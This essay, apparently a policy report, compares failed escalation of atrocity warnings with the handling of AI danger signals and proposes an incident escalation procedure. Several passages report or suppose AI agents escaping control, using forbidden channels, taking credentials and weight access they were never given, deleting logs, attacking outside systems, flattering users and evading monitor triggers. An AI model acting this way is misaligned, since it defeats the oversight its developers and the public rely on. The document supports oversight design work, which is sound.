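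The government bodies with the most technical knowledge have the least authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither began with a legal power to demand access or block a release, and companies do not have to send them the incident reports described above. Voluntary testing has some advantages. A company may show more to a tester that cannot fine it, and staff who examine many companies' models can notice a pattern no single developer would see. But a company can also stop cooperating when the results become inconvenient. If a tester finds something alarming in an unreleased model, it can tell the developer and brief its own government, which would have to find another legal power to stop the release.

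## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Where the warning stopped | Who would have borne the cost of acting | Could the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, January 1994 | Decision: New York forbade the raid and did not tell the Security Council | Peacekeepers, and the officials answerable for their deaths | Disputed for a raid; yes for telling the Council |
| Srebrenica, July 1995 | Escalation, then decision: Sarajevo turned requests down by telephone, and Janvier later chose to wait | Dutch soldiers, especially the hostages | Yes, if NATO agreed |
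| Sri Lanka, 2009 | Decision: senior officials would not stand by the casualty count | Aid staff, and the UN's relations with the government | Yes for publishing; no for stopping the army |
| Juba, July 2016 | Carrying out: no contingent sent troops to Terrain camp | Peacekeepers | The contingents could; the operations centre could only ask |
| Myanmar, 2017 | Decision: nobody chose between quiet diplomacy and public criticism | Aid agencies that needed official permission to work | Only the Secretary-General could settle the dispute |
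| El Fasher, 2024–25 | Decision, inside the British government | Britain, in its relations with the UAE | Yes for a public warning; no for a protection force |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (flattering model) | Belief: the testers' doubts were vague | OpenAI, through a delayed release | Yes |
| OpenAI, June 2025 (violent user) | Belief or decision; accounts conflict | OpenAI, and users whom police might visit by mistake | Yes for calling the police |
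| OpenAI, May–July 2026 (escaped agents) | Escalation: the leaders in charge of incidents did not know about the message board | OpenAI, through delayed tests | Yes |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Did not stop | Taxpayers and vaccinated people | Yes |
| Macedonia, 1992 | Did not stop | States that sent and paid for troops | Yes |
| South Sudan, 2013 | Did not stop | Peacekeepers | Yes |

In every case in the table, someone noticed a danger early enough to report it. That mostly reflects the choice of cases, because a disaster nobody saw coming leaves no warning to trace. Most of the failures came when someone had to pass the warning up or decide what to do about it. In each failure, at least one person or office that had received the warning could have taken a useful step, even where nobody at the UN could have stopped the killing.

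### Five explanations

Disbelief explains some of the early refusals at Srebrenica, where two headquarters thought the Serbs wanted only some ground in the south. It may also explain OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge user, if the company's version is right. Some Americans discounted Dallaire too. In *Bystanders to Genocide* (2001), the journalist Samantha Power quotes a military liaison officer who thought the general "meant well" but doubted that he knew what he was talking about. Disbelief doesn't explain El Fasher well, since British officials asked Raymond to publish his evidence. It also doesn't explain New York's handling of the January cable well, because the replies were too careful to have come from people who thought the cable was nonsense.

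Officials can also believe a warning of violence but misjudge its scale. About 50,000 people died in ethnic killing in neighbouring Burundi six months before the genocide in Rwanda, and few people abroad complained that governments had let it happen. *A Problem from Hell* (Power, 2002) reports that American officials expected something similar in Rwanda. Prudence Bushnell, the diplomat who managed the American response in the first weeks, remembered someone telling her that "these people do this from time to time".

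The limits of the mandate help explain why New York forbade Dallaire's raid, but not what happened at Srebrenica, where even the narrowest reading allowed close air support, or at OpenAI, which needed nobody's permission to pause a test. Officials also read their mandates unevenly. Annan's department ruled out a raid but was willing to have Dallaire confront Rwanda's president. *Beyond 'Do Something'*, published by War on the Rocks, quotes Annan's memoir, in which he wrote that he and his colleagues saw in Dallaire's request "the ingredients of a disaster" like the failed raid in Mogadishu. That suggests fear of casualties mattered at least as much as the Council's wording.

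The explanation that fits the most atrocity cases is that acting would have caused quick, visible trouble for the officials or governments concerned, while inaction would mostly hurt other people. This was true in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and El Fasher. Two weeks into the Rwandan genocide, Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch asked Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, how to get the government to do more. Lake told her to "make more noise", because the phones were not ringing.

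But institutions also refused steps that would have demanded little of them. The UN would not protect one informant's family, and OpenAI could have paused a single experiment on 27 June 2026 but did not. Institutions also sometimes act even when it is difficult or dangerous. The UN mission in South Sudan kept its gates open after two peacekeepers died defending civilians at Akobo.

From April to June 1994, officials chose much of their language for fear of creating a duty to act. Power adds that American officials wrongly thought the Genocide Convention required military intervention. They could instead have threatened prosecutions, frozen assets or jammed the radio broadcasts that helped coordinate the killing. Some people who cared about the victims avoided the word "genocide" because they feared they wouldn't be invited to the next meeting if they turned out to be wrong.

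This explanation does not fit January 1994, when nobody had to classify anything, or El Fasher, which fell nine months after the United States had formally called the killings in Sudan genocide. It fits Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold better, since the company declared that it had met the threshold when doing so brought few new duties.

Softened or divided information was decisive in the case of OpenAI's agents and important at Srebrenica. In the Sri Lanka case, officials did not give the Security Council totals or say who was firing. Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility* faults UN staff over Rwanda for not giving Council members adequate information. The main counterexamples are Myanmar, where the UN published its findings, and El Fasher, where Raymond briefed the Foreign Secretary's staff.

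Fear of the consequences can lead people to soften or withhold information. Power found that warnings about Rwanda stopped with the State Department's African desk officers because the officers assumed their superiors would not want to hear them. Someone tracing the paperwork would call this a failure to escalate and could miss that the officers were responding to what they thought their superiors wanted.

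### Politics, culture and persuasion

Power interviewed more than 300 Americans about their country's responses to genocide. In the preface to *A Problem from Hell*, she concludes that policymakers knew a great deal about the crimes and had many chances to reduce them. She used to call American policy in Bosnia a failure but changed her mind: "The system, as it stands now, is working." No president had made preventing genocide a priority, and none had suffered politically for his indifference.

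She writes that most officials who opposed American involvement in Rwanda thought they were doing all they could and should, given other American interests. She does not accuse them of wanting people to die.

Her comparison of Rwanda and Bosnia is the most useful part of the argument. Bosnia prompted cabinet-level meetings, constant newspaper columns and more State Department resignations than Vietnam did. Rwanda prompted no resignations, and no cabinet-level meeting was held during the genocide. Yet for more than three years, the attention to Bosnia led to sanctions, denunciations and aid but no serious bombing.

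Policy changed in the summer of 1995, after Srebrenica fell. Senator Bob Dole won a veto-proof majority for a bill to end the arms embargo on Bosnia's Muslims. Power explains that ending the embargo would have led European peacekeepers to withdraw and American forces to go in to get them out, so Clinton could no longer count on staying out of the war. "I'm getting creamed," he told his advisers. NATO began its bombing campaign in August.

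A review from the Hoover Institution objects that even a superpower has to choose between conflicting aims. This is true, but many of the steps Power has in mind, such as jamming a radio station, would have required few resources. The political scientist Anjali Dayal makes a better objection in *Beyond 'Do Something'*. Governments spent two years helping to negotiate Rwanda's peace agreement, then treated the problem as solved and kept trying to implement the agreement as it collapsed. She quotes the scholar Bruce Jones, who calls Rwanda "a story about the failure of actions taken". In her view, greater political will is not enough if officials cannot recognise that their policy has stopped working.

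Michael Barnett worked at the American mission to the UN in 1993 and 1994. He recalls that in April 1994 he was probably writing talking points in favour of withdrawing the peacekeepers. In *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), he argues that the UN's indifference came from reasoned choices by people who thought they were behaving morally. They reasoned that they could not help everyone and that another disaster might destroy peacekeeping, so they adopted rules about where peacekeepers belonged, above all that there had to be a peace to keep. One of Barnett's bosses concluded that, under these rules, peacekeepers would be absent when they were really needed.

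This explains how decent people could refuse help without feeling that they were doing wrong, which Power's account of political incentives does not. The rules' influence on decisions is harder to establish, because the rules also suited governments that wanted small, cheap missions. Barnett himself holds that the United States obstructed plans for reinforcements in May 1994. South Sudan also shows that UN culture could change, since by 2013 the mission there had written guidelines that drew on the memory of Srebrenica.

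Parts of the culture Barnett described have lasted, though. In Just Security's *Why the United Nations Keeps Failing Victims of Atrocity Crimes*, a former special adviser to the Secretary-General on the responsibility to protect describes an unwritten rule against sounding the alarm when the rest of the UN opposes it. Other departments feared that even mentioning atrocities could upset a peace process or endanger access for aid. Her post, which she held from 2019 to 2021, was part-time and unpaid, and her office had fewer than 15 staff to watch every member state.

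Meyer, De Franco and Otto think both kinds of account pay too little attention to the people giving the warning. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) argue that the literature overemphasises political will and treats warning as unproblematic. In the concluding chapter by all three scholars, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, they find that most analyses of foreign countries were not clearly presented as warnings, or hid the warning in hedged language and routine reporting. De Franco's essay for Zapata and colleagues adds that persuasion depends on trust between the person warning and the recipient. The most effective warners are often senior officials who know whom to approach and when. A warning can also come too early for a recipient who is busy with other crises.

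Some warnings could have been presented more persuasively. Dallaire put his account of a possible extermination under a heading about protecting an informant, and OpenAI's testers said only that a model felt slightly off. But better persuasion would probably not have changed Britain's policy on the UAE, because officials already seem to have believed Raymond. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat Darfur in 2004 as a successful crisis warning, but found that the same two officials, one American and one from the UN, had different effects on different organisations. Because the officials were the same, the difference may lie in the recipients.

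Opinions also differ on how far a warner is responsible for persuading the recipient. Henry Kissinger reportedly complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Proctor says Grønning and Stenslie imply that an intelligence service's duty to persuade has limits. Meyer leaves room for blaming recipients as well, since he told an audience at King's College London that better warnings would make it easier to hold decision-makers accountable for rejecting them.

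Power and Meyer's group disagree about Rwanda partly because they focus on different periods. Meyer's group doubts the supposed warnings from before the genocide. Much of Power's strongest evidence concerns the period after 6 April. Within three days of that date, American diplomats in Kigali reported that extremists meant to eliminate the Tutsi. Weak warnings can therefore explain some of the inaction in February, but they do little to excuse the inaction in May.

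### Getting used to danger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offers an explanation that doesn't depend on cynical leaders or weak warnings. She studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights. Engineers and managers examined the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying, and each safe return made the next exception easier to approve. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard after careful thought, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard. Staff who arrive later may not know that anyone considered it dangerous.

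The American reaction to Burundi was somewhat similar, because 50,000 deaths without consequences made mass killing look routine. The idea also fits some of what happened at OpenAI in 2026, where staff continued or resumed testing after each early sign of trouble.

Too little evidence is public to say that OpenAI's staff had become used to such behaviour. The shuttle programme had years of damaged seals, whereas these events took less than two months. The people who found the message board in June may also never have spoken to those who saw it in May, and if they didn't know about the earlier exception, they could not have grown used to it. Vaughan's explanation becomes much more plausible if California is right that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, and if staff saw dozens of those cases end harmlessly. The best evidence for it would be a message in which someone gave an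 earlier escape as a reason not to worry about a new one.

### Lack of will or bad design

A junior official may not pass on a warning because there is no procedure for doing so, or because they know that nobody senior wants it, and the two cases look the same from outside.

One way to distinguish poor procedures from a lack of will is to see what happens when an institution's procedures improve but its incentives stay the same. American procedures for atrocity alerts did not save El Fasher, which suggests a lack of will.

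The reverse test is to change the incentives and leave the procedures as they are. Bosnia in the summer of 1995 comes close, because Dole's bill strengthened the incentive to act and bombing followed within weeks. But in late July Boutros-Ghali also handed his authority over air strikes to Janvier, which simplified the chain of approvals. Because the incentives and procedures improved together, we can't tell from Bosnia how much either change would have achieved alone.

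Internal records could show more about why officials delayed. If officials said what evidence they needed and acted when they got it, they probably delayed because they lacked information. If they responded to every report by asking for another, as Ferguson says the Foreign Office did, more evidence would not have been enough. Publishing the British options paper of October 2024 and any advice to ministers would show whether ministers rejected the more ambitious options or never saw them.

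The distinction weakens over time because leaders choose which design flaws to fix. If a flaw survives repeated inquiries, that is good evidence that somebody with influence prefers it. Nobody can say that Annan's staff deliberately created the gap between the UN's human rights and peacekeeping offices in 1993. But in 2019, after inquiries into several disasters, the UN still relied on a part-time, unpaid adviser to warn of atrocities. The adviser blames member states that consider the post illegitimate and oppose funding it.

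### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI company often discovers the danger in its own records, so it is both the source of the warning and its recipient. This removes some of the problems that Meyer, De Franco and Otto describe. OpenAI could read what its agents had written, so it did not have to decide whether to trust a foreign informant. But people inside the company still have to persuade each other, as the testers' vague doubts about the flattering model showed.

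The company also controls who else finds out. Satellites could photograph El Fasher without the RSF's permission, and refugees from Rakhine could describe what the army had done. Outsiders cannot observe a model that a company uses only internally in the same way. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, but only once agents were inside its systems. METR usually sees what a developer agrees to show it, so its position is closer to that of aid agencies in Sri Lanka than that of the Yale lab.

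Inaction is much harder to excuse when an institution controls the system that poses the risk. A company can stop its own model without troops or a Security Council vote, and no army will retaliate. Two of the best defences in the atrocity cases, that other governments would have blocked action and that peacekeepers would have died, therefore mostly do not apply. But a company's control has limits. OpenAI could ban the Tumbler Ridge user but could not search her house, and no company can recall a model that others have already downloaded. A company that pauses alone also leaves its rivals free to continue, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its unilateral promise.

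Profit works against this advantage. The officials who forbade Dallaire's raid earned nothing from the militia's weapons, but an AI company may earn a great deal from the system it has to consider stopping. Its loss depends on what it stops. Suppose pausing one experiment costs $100,000, while withdrawing a major product for a week costs $350 million. If the possible harm and the chance of preventing it are the same, the probability of harm must be 3,500 times as high to justify withdrawing the product. If a 0.01% risk is just enough to justify pausing the experiment, withdrawing the product would require a 35% risk.

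The company may bear more of the harm than distant governments do in an atrocity, which would lower both figures. OpenAI's agents stole the company's own secrets as well as attacking Hugging Face, and it now faces lawsuits over both the hack and the shooting. But the example is a reason to be cautious about the new rule that staff should pause an activity when they cannot explain an alert. Even if OpenAI followed that rule in its research tests, that would not show whether it would also do so when an alert concerned its main source of revenue.

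There is also little history from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Rwanda had seen massacres before, so analysts could ask whether the next would be larger, but no comparable record exists of AI systems causing mass deaths. A person carried out the eight killings at Tumbler Ridge, and none of the incidents with AI agents is known to have injured anyone. AI harm on the scale of Rwanda is still a forecast, so warnings about it deserve more doubt than a report that soldiers are separating men from their families.

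Precedents sometimes misled decision-makers, though. American officials underestimated Rwanda because of what they had seen in Burundi, the UN was afraid to search for weapons after Somalia, and the memory of the 1918 flu made a few infections at Fort Dix look like the start of a catastrophe. Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky, because it may come too late. Regan Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* points out that the attack itself is usually what confirms the warning. AI companies are quickly acquiring precedents for smaller incidents.

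The cases also differ in how much time there was to act. El Fasher was under siege for about a year and a half, while OpenAI's agents did serious damage within hours of an alert, which is too little time to assemble a coalition or commission a study. Failures to pass information on therefore matter even more in AI, and so does giving the person on duty authority to act, as the South Sudan guidelines did. The evidence about who bears the losses also applies to AI, because it depends on how people respond to incentives, not on the source of the danger.

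The lessons about mandates apply less well to AI companies, which rarely lack permission to stop their own systems. But a safety researcher or an on-call engineer may lack that permission, and could easily repeat the mistake Annan's department made in January 1994 by treating a lack of authority to act as a reason not to tell the person who has it.

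## Designing an escalation process for AI danger signals

Before a danger signal arrives, an institution has to settle who may raise it, who must decide, by when, what happens if nobody decides, who else is told, and how people who refuse to act must record their refusal. AI companies have settled these questions in different ways or not at all. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They recommended written escalation protocols and regular drills. Aviation, spaceflight, diplomacy and public health have had escalation processes for years, and their records show what an AI company could copy and what would probably go wrong.

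### Who may raise a signal

People who see a danger need a way to report it without going through their own managers. In Sri Lanka, the staff who counted the dead worked several levels below the officials who rejected the count. At OpenAI in 2026, a team saw agents using a forbidden message board weeks before the leaders in charge of incidents understood what it was.

American aviation has had a system for reporting safety problems since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew had discussed how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Crews at United Airlines had found similar wording confusing. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, says United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information. But NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United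 shared an incident from that October only within the company.

The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. Their union wanted someone else to receive the reports, and NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over. By 2023, NASA was receiving more than 100,000 reports a year.

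A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days avoids a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident, or the FAA has found another violation by the pilot in the past five years. NASA removes the names and destroys the original reports. People also file reports for reasons other than immunity, since AOPA says about 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule.

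An AI company could let employees, contractors and outside evaluators report to a body that can neither dismiss nor fine anyone. But confidentiality would be harder to keep than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Perhaps five people know about a particular model test, so removing a name may not hide who wrote the report. Legal protection therefore matters more for AI staff. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect American workers who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", even if no law has been broken.

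A serious weakness of NASA's scheme is that the people who read the reports have no authority to fix anything. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports its findings in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two nearby routes and aeroplanes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. After one earlier near miss, a working group advised the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route (Eno Center for Transportation, *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*), but the FAA did neither.

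The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that an investigator found the FAA mostly reviewed close encounters between aircraft one at a time, asking whether someone had broken a rule, and missed the pattern. She also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. NASA had begun taking confidential reports almost 50 years earlier.

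### Alarm fatigue

If more people and more software can raise signals, recipients will get more false ones. Research that Homendy cites found that 81–87% of alerts from the system that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions were nuisance alerts. In the half hour before the crash, the alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. The controller responded to the last alert within about six seconds, so there is no good evidence that he had stopped listening. But the system gave him the same alert whether two aircraft were about to collide or already flying apart. The NTSB asked for alerts that differ by severity.

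NASA handles the volume of reports by having two analysts screen each one within five working days. By the end of 2023, it had sent out 7,436 safety alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or about one for every 280. Five days is far too slow for AI agents, so a company needs a separate, much faster route for alerts about a running model.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels that could help companies sort alerts. Sporadic incidents in real use are level 2, and strategic concealment or measurable harm is level 4. Sorting won't eliminate false alarms, but a company can limit the work most of them create. Hundreds of false alarms are tolerable if each takes one engineer half an hour.

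### Who must decide

Nobody in the UN was responsible for choosing between quiet diplomacy and public criticism in Myanmar. NASA had a similar gap in January 2003, after a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked informally for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers dropped the request when they could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. Columbia broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts.

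The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's safety staff lacked authority and independence. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent safety" system that investigators had criticised after the Challenger disaster. The board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding, to control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. A manager who was behind schedule would no longer be able to approve his own exception. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress that NASA should not count on managers to step in "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

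NASA set up the authority in 2005. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle landed safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since damaged shuttles had often landed safely before. By then NASA had reorganised the authority to run through its field centres.

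An AI company should name one person to decide how to respond to danger signals, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person's pay should not depend on releasing the model. She should be able to restrict the model on her own, but lifting a restriction should require a second signature. This would make some unnecessary pauses more likely, but it would prevent a failure like the one at Terrain camp in Juba, where no contingent was required to send troops, although any of them could have.

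The decision-maker also has to be close enough to act in time. The rules called for testing the controllers for alcohol within two hours of the Washington collision if possible. The FAA left the decision to a management review, which took almost three and a half hours. The controllers had gone home by then, and nobody ever tested them for alcohol. The NTSB recommended letting an on-site supervisor decide.

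### By when, and on what evidence

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report of disease and, if the event qualifies, must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, they must notify the WHO. For a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, they must report even a single case, whatever the answers.

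The International Health Regulations require countries to notify WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, which prevents officials from waiting until they are sure. But the 24 hours start only once officials have made the assessment, and WHO cannot punish a late assessment. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about reports of pneumonia in Wuhan. China first replied on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) lists WHO's lack of enforcement powers among the reasons that countries coordinated so badly during COVID-19.

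Prompt reporting can also harm those who report. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted travel from southern Africa.

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. They added a "pandemic emergency", an alert level above the existing international emergency, and required each country to name an authority responsible for applying the regulations. They also created a committee to help countries comply, but set no penalty for late notification. The amendments took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which had rejected them.

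*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list for AI. Companies would escalate immediately, without first having to show harm, if a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or if the developer lost control of a model. Companies would also group incidents with a common cause, which the FAA failed to do in Washington.

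One set of criteria, when tried on ten incidents, excluded the Tumbler Ridge shooting because AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. Companies therefore need a separate test for danger signals about users.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests basing the trigger on the company's own claims. Before releasing a model, a company would write down why the model does not threaten national security, and it would have to report within 24 hours any event that weakened part of that argument. American nuclear plants already follow similar reporting rules. In 2024 one had to notify its regulator because a backup containment system had not worked for eight hours, although no meltdown was expected. Ortega admits that companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests letting the government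 review the argument before release.

### If nobody decides

When UN headquarters never answered Dallaire's draft rules of engagement, no default action settled what the silence meant.

Some companies have left open whether they will act on a danger signal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI half marks for its incident procedures because of phrases like "if we determine it is warranted". Under xAI's framework, the company "may" shut a system down in a severe emergency, which also allows it to do nothing.

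Stock exchanges show how a default can work. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and nobody has to agree that investors are panicking. This happened four times in March 2020. China tried a similar rule in January 2016, with a short pause at 5% and closure for the day at 7%, and dropped it after four trading days. Once prices had fallen 5%, investors apparently rushed to sell before the 7% limit closed the market.

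Staff at AI companies might also change their behaviour near a trigger, for example by making a monitor less sensitive before a deadline. A model that could recognise the trigger might stay just below it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, but planned and authorised escalation against a system that is deliberately resisting control. The engineer who responds to an alert will not know which of these she is facing. The sensible compromise is to automate the small, reversible steps and have people decide on the large ones by a set deadline.

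### Who else is told

Even if the company is still unsure what happened, it should promptly alert anyone who can check a signal or protect themselves from it, as the Philadelphia police could have done with Claude's false tip.

Ortega would require a contact at each company and a government telephone line staffed at all hours. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal powers in a crisis, with triggers agreed beforehand. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a British proposal for emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models. In September 2025, China issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

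Every additional recipient could leak the report. Under the health regulations, WHO generally keeps a country's notification confidential until it declares an emergency or needs to warn others. An AI company could similarly send a short notice of what its model did and which systems it reached, and show the technical details only to cleared inspectors. This would limit the damage from a leak, but someone who thinks officials are suppressing a warning will still be tempted to publish it, as diplomats did in Sri Lanka.

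### Recording a refusal

A written refusal, with a name and a reason, would have settled who in the British government chose the least ambitious plan for Sudan.

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971 for diplomats who disagree with policy. Under its rules, the Secretary of State's planning staff acknowledge a message within two working days and normally reply in 30 to 60 working days. The rules also forbid anyone from punishing the author. In one of the channel's first uses, American diplomats in Dacca protested against their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept his policy, and Archer Blood, the consul general who had endorsed the message, lost his post.

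On 13 July 2021, about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Kabul fell on 15 August, before even the shorter of the channel's reply periods had ended. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said he had read the message and responded. The warning had reached the right person, but the channel guarantees only a reply, not action.

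The message soon reached the press, and in 2023 a congressional committee demanded a copy. Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would stop dissenting if they expected Congress to read what they wrote. Lawyers for AI companies have a similar worry about written records, because people suing the companies can use them.

A researcher quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* argues that reporting incidents lowers this risk, since a company has to show that it acted reasonably. That is true for a company that responded well, but an engineer who writes "I think this is dangerous" does not know how the case will end, and the note could be the plaintiffs' best evidence.

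Under American aviation law, courts cannot use the NTSB's conclusions about an accident in a lawsuit for damages, though they can hear the underlying facts. Legislators could protect an AI company's internal safety analysis in the same way while leaving its logs open to courts. A company cannot give itself that protection, but it can make it harder to proceed without a written record. If work pauses by default, and lifting the pause requires a signed form with the evidence, the estimated risk and the reason for lifting it, a manager who wants to continue has to create that record.

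### One signal over 72 hours

Suppose an AI company uses its newest model as an agent in its own research. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, monitoring software detects that the agent has used a password nobody gave it to access the model's weights. The company fears that the model could copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

Under the earlier rule, acting is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would avert. When several responses are available, the company should compare each with the next milder one, counting only the extra cost and the extra loss it would avert. The figures below are invented and assume a loss of $10 billion.

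| Response | Extra cost | Extra share of harm averted | Worth doing if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze one project's agents | $10,000 | 50% | 0.0002% |
| Cut all copies used internally off from the internet and the weights | $5 million | 30% | 0.17% |
| Stop all internal use | $50 million | 10% | 5% |
| Also withdraw the public product for a week | $350 million | 5% | 70% |

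The $10 billion is the loss to everyone. If the company counted only the 1% it would bear itself, every threshold would be 100 times as high, and it would never stop internal use. People outside the company should therefore help set the loss figure, well before any alert.

| Hour | Who decides | Evidence and estimated chance of harm | Options short of full shutdown | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
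| 0 | Monitoring software | Unauthorised password; 1 in 1,000 similar alerts was serious (0.1%) | Freeze the project's agents and save the logs | The freeze is automatic |
| ½ | On-call engineer | No innocent explanation yet (0.1%) | Resume, cancel the password, or keep the freeze | The freeze stays and the safety officer is paged |
| 3 | Safety officer on duty | The agent deleted a log entry, and an agent on another project did the same (2%) | Cancel all agents' passwords, or cut off every internal copy | Software cuts them off at hour 4 |
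| 12 | Head of model safety | An agent wrote that a copy elsewhere would be useful; no sign that one exists (8%) | Require human approval for each action, return to an older model, or stop internal use | Internal use stops at hour 14 |
| 24 | Head of model safety | Same evidence; cause unknown (8%) | Send the government a short notice or a full report | A prepared notice goes out automatically |
| 36 | Government duty officer | The notice and the logs (8%) | Send inspectors, or ask other developers to look for the same behaviour | The case passes to the agency's director |
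| 48 | Agency director | A setup error explains the first project but not the second; other developers have found nothing (3%) | Accept the company's plan, require outside tests, or extend the restrictions | The restrictions stay for seven more days, and the agency must explain its silence to legislators |
| 72 | Head of model safety and chief executive, with the agency's consent | Outside testers cannot reproduce the behaviour (1%) | Resume internal use with or without access to the internet and the weights | Internal use stays stopped until the seven days end |

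At hour 72, a 1% chance is below the threshold for stopping internal use but above the threshold for cutting the model off from the internet and its weights. The two signatories should let researchers use the model again with those restrictions in place. The public product stays available throughout, because 8% is far below the 70% threshold for withdrawing it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists other intermediate steps, such as isolating some of the servers that run a model or freezing further training.

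The company may have spent $55 million responding to a setup error and an oddity nobody could explain. Stopping internal use was still reasonable at 8%, because its expected benefit was $80 million and its cost was $50 million.

In practice, the percentages would be much less precise. If staff at hour 12 put the risk anywhere between 3% and 15%, the 5% threshold would fall inside their range. They could not use the rule to resolve their disagreement, so the default would apply at hour 14. The estimate at hour 0 also relies on a record of similar alerts, which a company will not have for a new kind of behaviour.

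The agency in this example can extend restrictions. Among existing bodies, only the European AI Office could come close to doing that. TechRound reports that a proposed British amendment would create an emergency power to shut down AI systems, but the government has not approved it. An executive quoted in the article argues that by the time someone has to switch a system off entirely, "the warning signs have already been missed". That is often true, though with a fast-moving agent there may be only minutes between the first sign and the need to switch it off.

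### Competitors who do not stop

At hour 12 someone will object that rivals are still working. Stopping internal use from then until hour 72 gives those rivals two and a half days, which is a small loss. The agency can also ask rivals to check their own models, as the duty officer does at hour 36, so that the company that reported first is not the only one under scrutiny.

If the investigators had found that the behaviour came from a training method every developer uses, and that fixing it would take a year, no internal procedure could solve the problem. The company would have to choose between falling behind and accepting the danger. Only a rule that also bound its rivals would remove that choice, and a government can impose such a rule only on companies it can regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the United States and China will agree on such rules before a crisis.

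### Leaders who can rewrite the rule

NASA reorganised its technical authority soon after creating it, and Anthropic reworded its research threshold a week before the date of its next assessment. Both had respectable reasons. A company can make such changes harder by publishing any weakening of its rules 90 days before it takes effect, which would give staff and outsiders time to object. It can also refuse to apply new wording to an open case, so that nobody could change the 5% threshold at hour 11. Stricter rules could apply immediately.

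A chief executive and board who are determined to continue can still wait out the 90-day notice period, or break the rule and accept the criticism. Company procedure cannot prevent this, because they control it. Legislators could put the notice period into law, with fines large enough to deter violations. The company's leaders could then no longer drop it on their own, though they could still lobby for its repeal.
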